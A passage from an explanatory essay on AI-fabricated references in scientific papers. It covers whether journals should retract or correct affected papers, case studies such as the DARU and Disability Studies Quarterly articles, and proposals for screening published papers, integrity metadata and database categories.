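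David Resnik disagrees, and told Retraction Watch that the decision "depends on the role the citation plays in supporting the results of the study". Topaz takes a similar view of his own findings. He would retract a paper if the fabricated references were central to its conclusions, but for one or two incidental ones he thinks "correction and transparency may be more proportionate than retraction".

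Suppose a sound trial of bright light for night-shift nurses cites an invented paper, "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial", once, as background. Bauchner and Rivara would have the journal retract the trial. Researchers who later pooled trials of bright light would normally leave it out, so its measurements would go unused even though nobody doubts them. Resnik and Topaz would have the journal publish a correction that identifies the invented reference. The authors would then find real support for the sentence that cited it or delete the sentence, and the trial would remain usable.

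In the urinary-diversion article, by contrast, 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated. Bauchner and Rivara would retract it, and Topaz used it as his example of a paper that deserves retraction. Resnik would probably agree, since a correction would have to remove most of the checked sources. The dispute is therefore mainly about the 2,564 papers with one or two fabricated references.

For those papers, the case for automatic retraction is weak. A commenter on the Retraction Watch report, replying to a peer reviewer, asked whether journals should also retract papers that cite real work for claims it doesn't support. Baethge and Jergas found that about 8% of quotations in medical papers have errors of that severity. If those errors were spread evenly, a paper with 40 quotations would have a 96% chance of containing at least one, and journals would have to retract nearly everything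 they publish. The peer reviewer had argued that fabricated references prove the authors never read what they cited, whereas a misquotation, the commenter pointed out, can come from a hasty reading of a real paper. That difference is a good reason to check the rest of the reference list and the authors' other papers, but it is little evidence of whether the trial's own data are sound.

The number of retractions would not be a serious obstacle. The Retraction Watch Database grew from 40,000 entries in June 2023 to more than 60,000 in September 2025, or about 9,000 a year. At that rate, another 2,810 retractions would be roughly four months' worth.

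A strict rule does have the practical advantage of speed, because the editor would only have to establish that the cited paper doesn't exist. Under Resnik's test, the editor also has to decide how much the reference matters, and the authors can contest that decision for months.

### The DARU article

On 13 November 2025 *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article that criticised PubPeer as vulnerable to "misuse" and "hyper-skepticism". Five of its 17 references do not appear to exist, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One credits Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a 2019 article in *Nature* called "A new kind of watchdog is shaking up research", which he did not write. Another names John Ioannidis of Stanford, but its DOI leads to a study of bone death in rabbits' hips. Three more references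 have wrong DOIs or links.

Retraction Watch has a stake in this story because Oransky also sits on the board of PubPeer's foundation. But anyone can look up the references, and commenters on PubPeer soon reported the same five. On 19 November, six days after publication, the journal added an editor's note stating that the editor-in-chief knew of concerns and that action would follow "as appropriate" after an investigation. An editor's note is less formal than an expression of concern, and indexes generally don't record it.

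The editor-in-chief, Mohammad Abdollahi, is also the article's last author. He told Retraction Watch that he had been "really blind to the submission process" and that the journal's two programs for detecting plagiarism and AI-generated text had found nothing. Neither task involves looking up references. He said the last two authors to edit the paper had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and this had "caused issues".

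Springer Nature publishes the journal on behalf of Tehran University of Medical Sciences. Maria Hodges, a publishing director at Springer Nature, called the matter "a complex case" involving a journal that an outside party owns. Almost a year later, Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (4 November 2026) reported that the journal still had not updated the article.

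Confirming that five titles don't exist takes an afternoon at most. It was probably harder to settle who should decide what to do about the article, because Abdollahi could not properly judge his own work and the publisher doesn't own the journal. A rule requiring automatic retraction would not have settled who should decide.

Another Springer Nature journal acted much faster when the corresponding author asked for a retraction. 李想俣 and 梅宝 report that in December 2025 *China Population and Development Studies* retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong that it had published two months earlier. The paper contained references fabricated by AI.

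### The scholars who received an email

A fabricated reference usually credits a real person with work they never did. Few journals seem to tell the people concerned, but *Disability Studies Quarterly* did. The case began two weeks after the editors published an issue, when a reader emailed to say that an article cited them for a paper they had not written (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026, *Editors' Introduction*).

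The editors confirmed this, checked all 117 of the article's footnotes, and found five more citations that appeared to be invented by AI. The article's history showed that all six were added after the first round of peer review, so a check at submission would have missed them. The author confirmed using AI to generate a list of references to strengthen the citations, and the editors retracted the article.

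They then wrote to the scholars the article had falsely cited. On 31 March 2026, the editor emailed one of them, Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to apologise and tell her about the retraction. Richardson told Retraction Watch (*Above and beyond*, 2026) that the message was "exceptionally thoughtful and caring", and that she suspected most such citations are never discovered.

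Writing to six people takes an editor very little effort and helps the correction, because the supposed author can confirm at once that a paper doesn't exist. Scholars who know about a false reference can also watch for it in other papers or in their own Google Scholar profiles. The journal now requires a DOI link for every reference that has one.

### How journals have decided so far

Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the 31 references in an editorial on academic freedom, written by a Taylor & Francis journal's own editors, did not exist or had wrong details. The publisher has since retracted the editorial because the editors could not explain the errors, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026). By contrast, the Polish journal *Biology of Sport* plans only to correct papers by its editor-in-chief,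 Piotr Zmijewski, who denies having used AI. In one of them, on the ages of football players, a PubPeer commenter counted 16 references to nonexistent sources and four that gave invented details for real papers.

| Publication | Faulty references | Outcome | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Disability Studies Quarterly* article | 6 false citations in 117 footnotes | Retraction | About six weeks at most |
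| Taylor & Francis editorial | At least 9 of 31 nonexistent or wrong | Retraction | About six months |
| PNAS commentary on the ageing brain | Most of a dozen or so | Retraction | Nine months |
| *DARU* article | 5 of 17 nonexistent | Editor's note only | Almost a year |
| *Biology of Sport* article on players' ages | 16 nonexistent, 4 distorted | Correction planned | – |

More fabricated references didn't always lead to a harsher outcome. One journal retracted an article over six, while another plans to correct an article with 16. The outcomes don't clearly follow Resnik's test either, though an outsider would have to read each article closely to judge what its references supported. The PNAS retraction was also based on the authors' use of AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's policy. Three of the five publications had an author who was also an editor of the journal. That share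 is surely higher than in the 2,810 papers, because reporters are more likely to cover such cases.

### Screening the back catalogue

Topaz and colleagues also want publishers to check already published papers for fabricated references. According to CIDRAP, the team wants publishers to correct or retract papers whose conclusions are compromised by such references. Publishers are well placed to do this because they have the reference lists and know how to reach the authors.

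The search would take fairly little work. A publisher with 100,000 articles of 40 references each would have to check 4 million references. A program with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 4,000 of them, and one person spending five minutes on each could clear them in roughly two months. At the audit's overall rate of one article in 880, about 110 articles would be affected, though the true number is probably several times higher. Each would need letters to the authors, a decision and a notice. If that took ten hours per article, even 110 articles would need 1,100 hours, over three times as long as clearing the false alarms.

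No publisher appears to have announced such a search by late 2026. Most publishers' statements concern new submissions. The Science journals said they had found no fabricated references in their published papers. This may mean that staff checked older papers, but 李想俣 and 梅宝 don't report how far back anyone looked.

Outsiders have found many of the known cases. An ecologist reading a 2024 book chapter tried to look up a study on rewilding and found no record of it (Retraction Watch, *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references*, 2026). The Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a second paper in July 2026 after an article in *Bioethics* exposed its fake references (Leiter, *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, 2026). Brune and colleagues report that a reader or peer reviewer caught every AI case identified or suspected at *Disability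 Studies Quarterly*. Publishers could start with the 2,810 papers in the audit, because the auditors have already checked their references.

### Integrity metadata

The team also proposes that indexing services add "integrity metadata" to article records, so that readers can judge how reliable the references are. PubMed, Crossref and OpenAlex would have to agree on a format and decide whose checks to accept. A useful entry would give the date of the check, the number of references checked, the number that nobody could find, and whether a person had confirmed the result. Without the number checked, readers could take "no problem found" to mean that every reference had passed, even if the program had skipped a quarter of them.

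A flag in Crossref could reach readers through reference-management software, as retraction alerts already do. The bigger difficulty is that, at the audit's precision of 91%, about one flag in 11 would be wrong. A public mark against a sound paper does more harm than a private query from an editor, so the indexes should show only confirmed cases and give authors a way to object.

Citation indexes could also use the metadata to remove false links. The fabricated references in the audit carried other articles' PMIDs, so an index that relies on PMIDs records citations to articles that the authors never cited. Removing these links would correct those articles' citation counts.

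Flags on affected articles would not remove the invented papers' entries from Google Scholar. Google would have to mark or delete those entries itself. There is no public sign that Google or any of the indexes had begun this work by late 2026.

### A category in the databases

The last proposal is the easiest to carry out. Topaz and colleagues want the major research-integrity databases to record fabricated references as a separate category. The Retraction Watch Database is the obvious place to start. Its staff would need a definition that separates invented papers from real ones cited with wrong details. Some retractions, like the one in PNAS, would need both this category and another reason. As of late 2026, the staff do not appear to have announced such a category.

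A category based on published notices would start with at most about 45 of the audit's 2,810 papers. To track the rest, the database would have to list papers that no journal has acted on, and its staff would have to confirm each case themselves instead of relying on a journal's decision.
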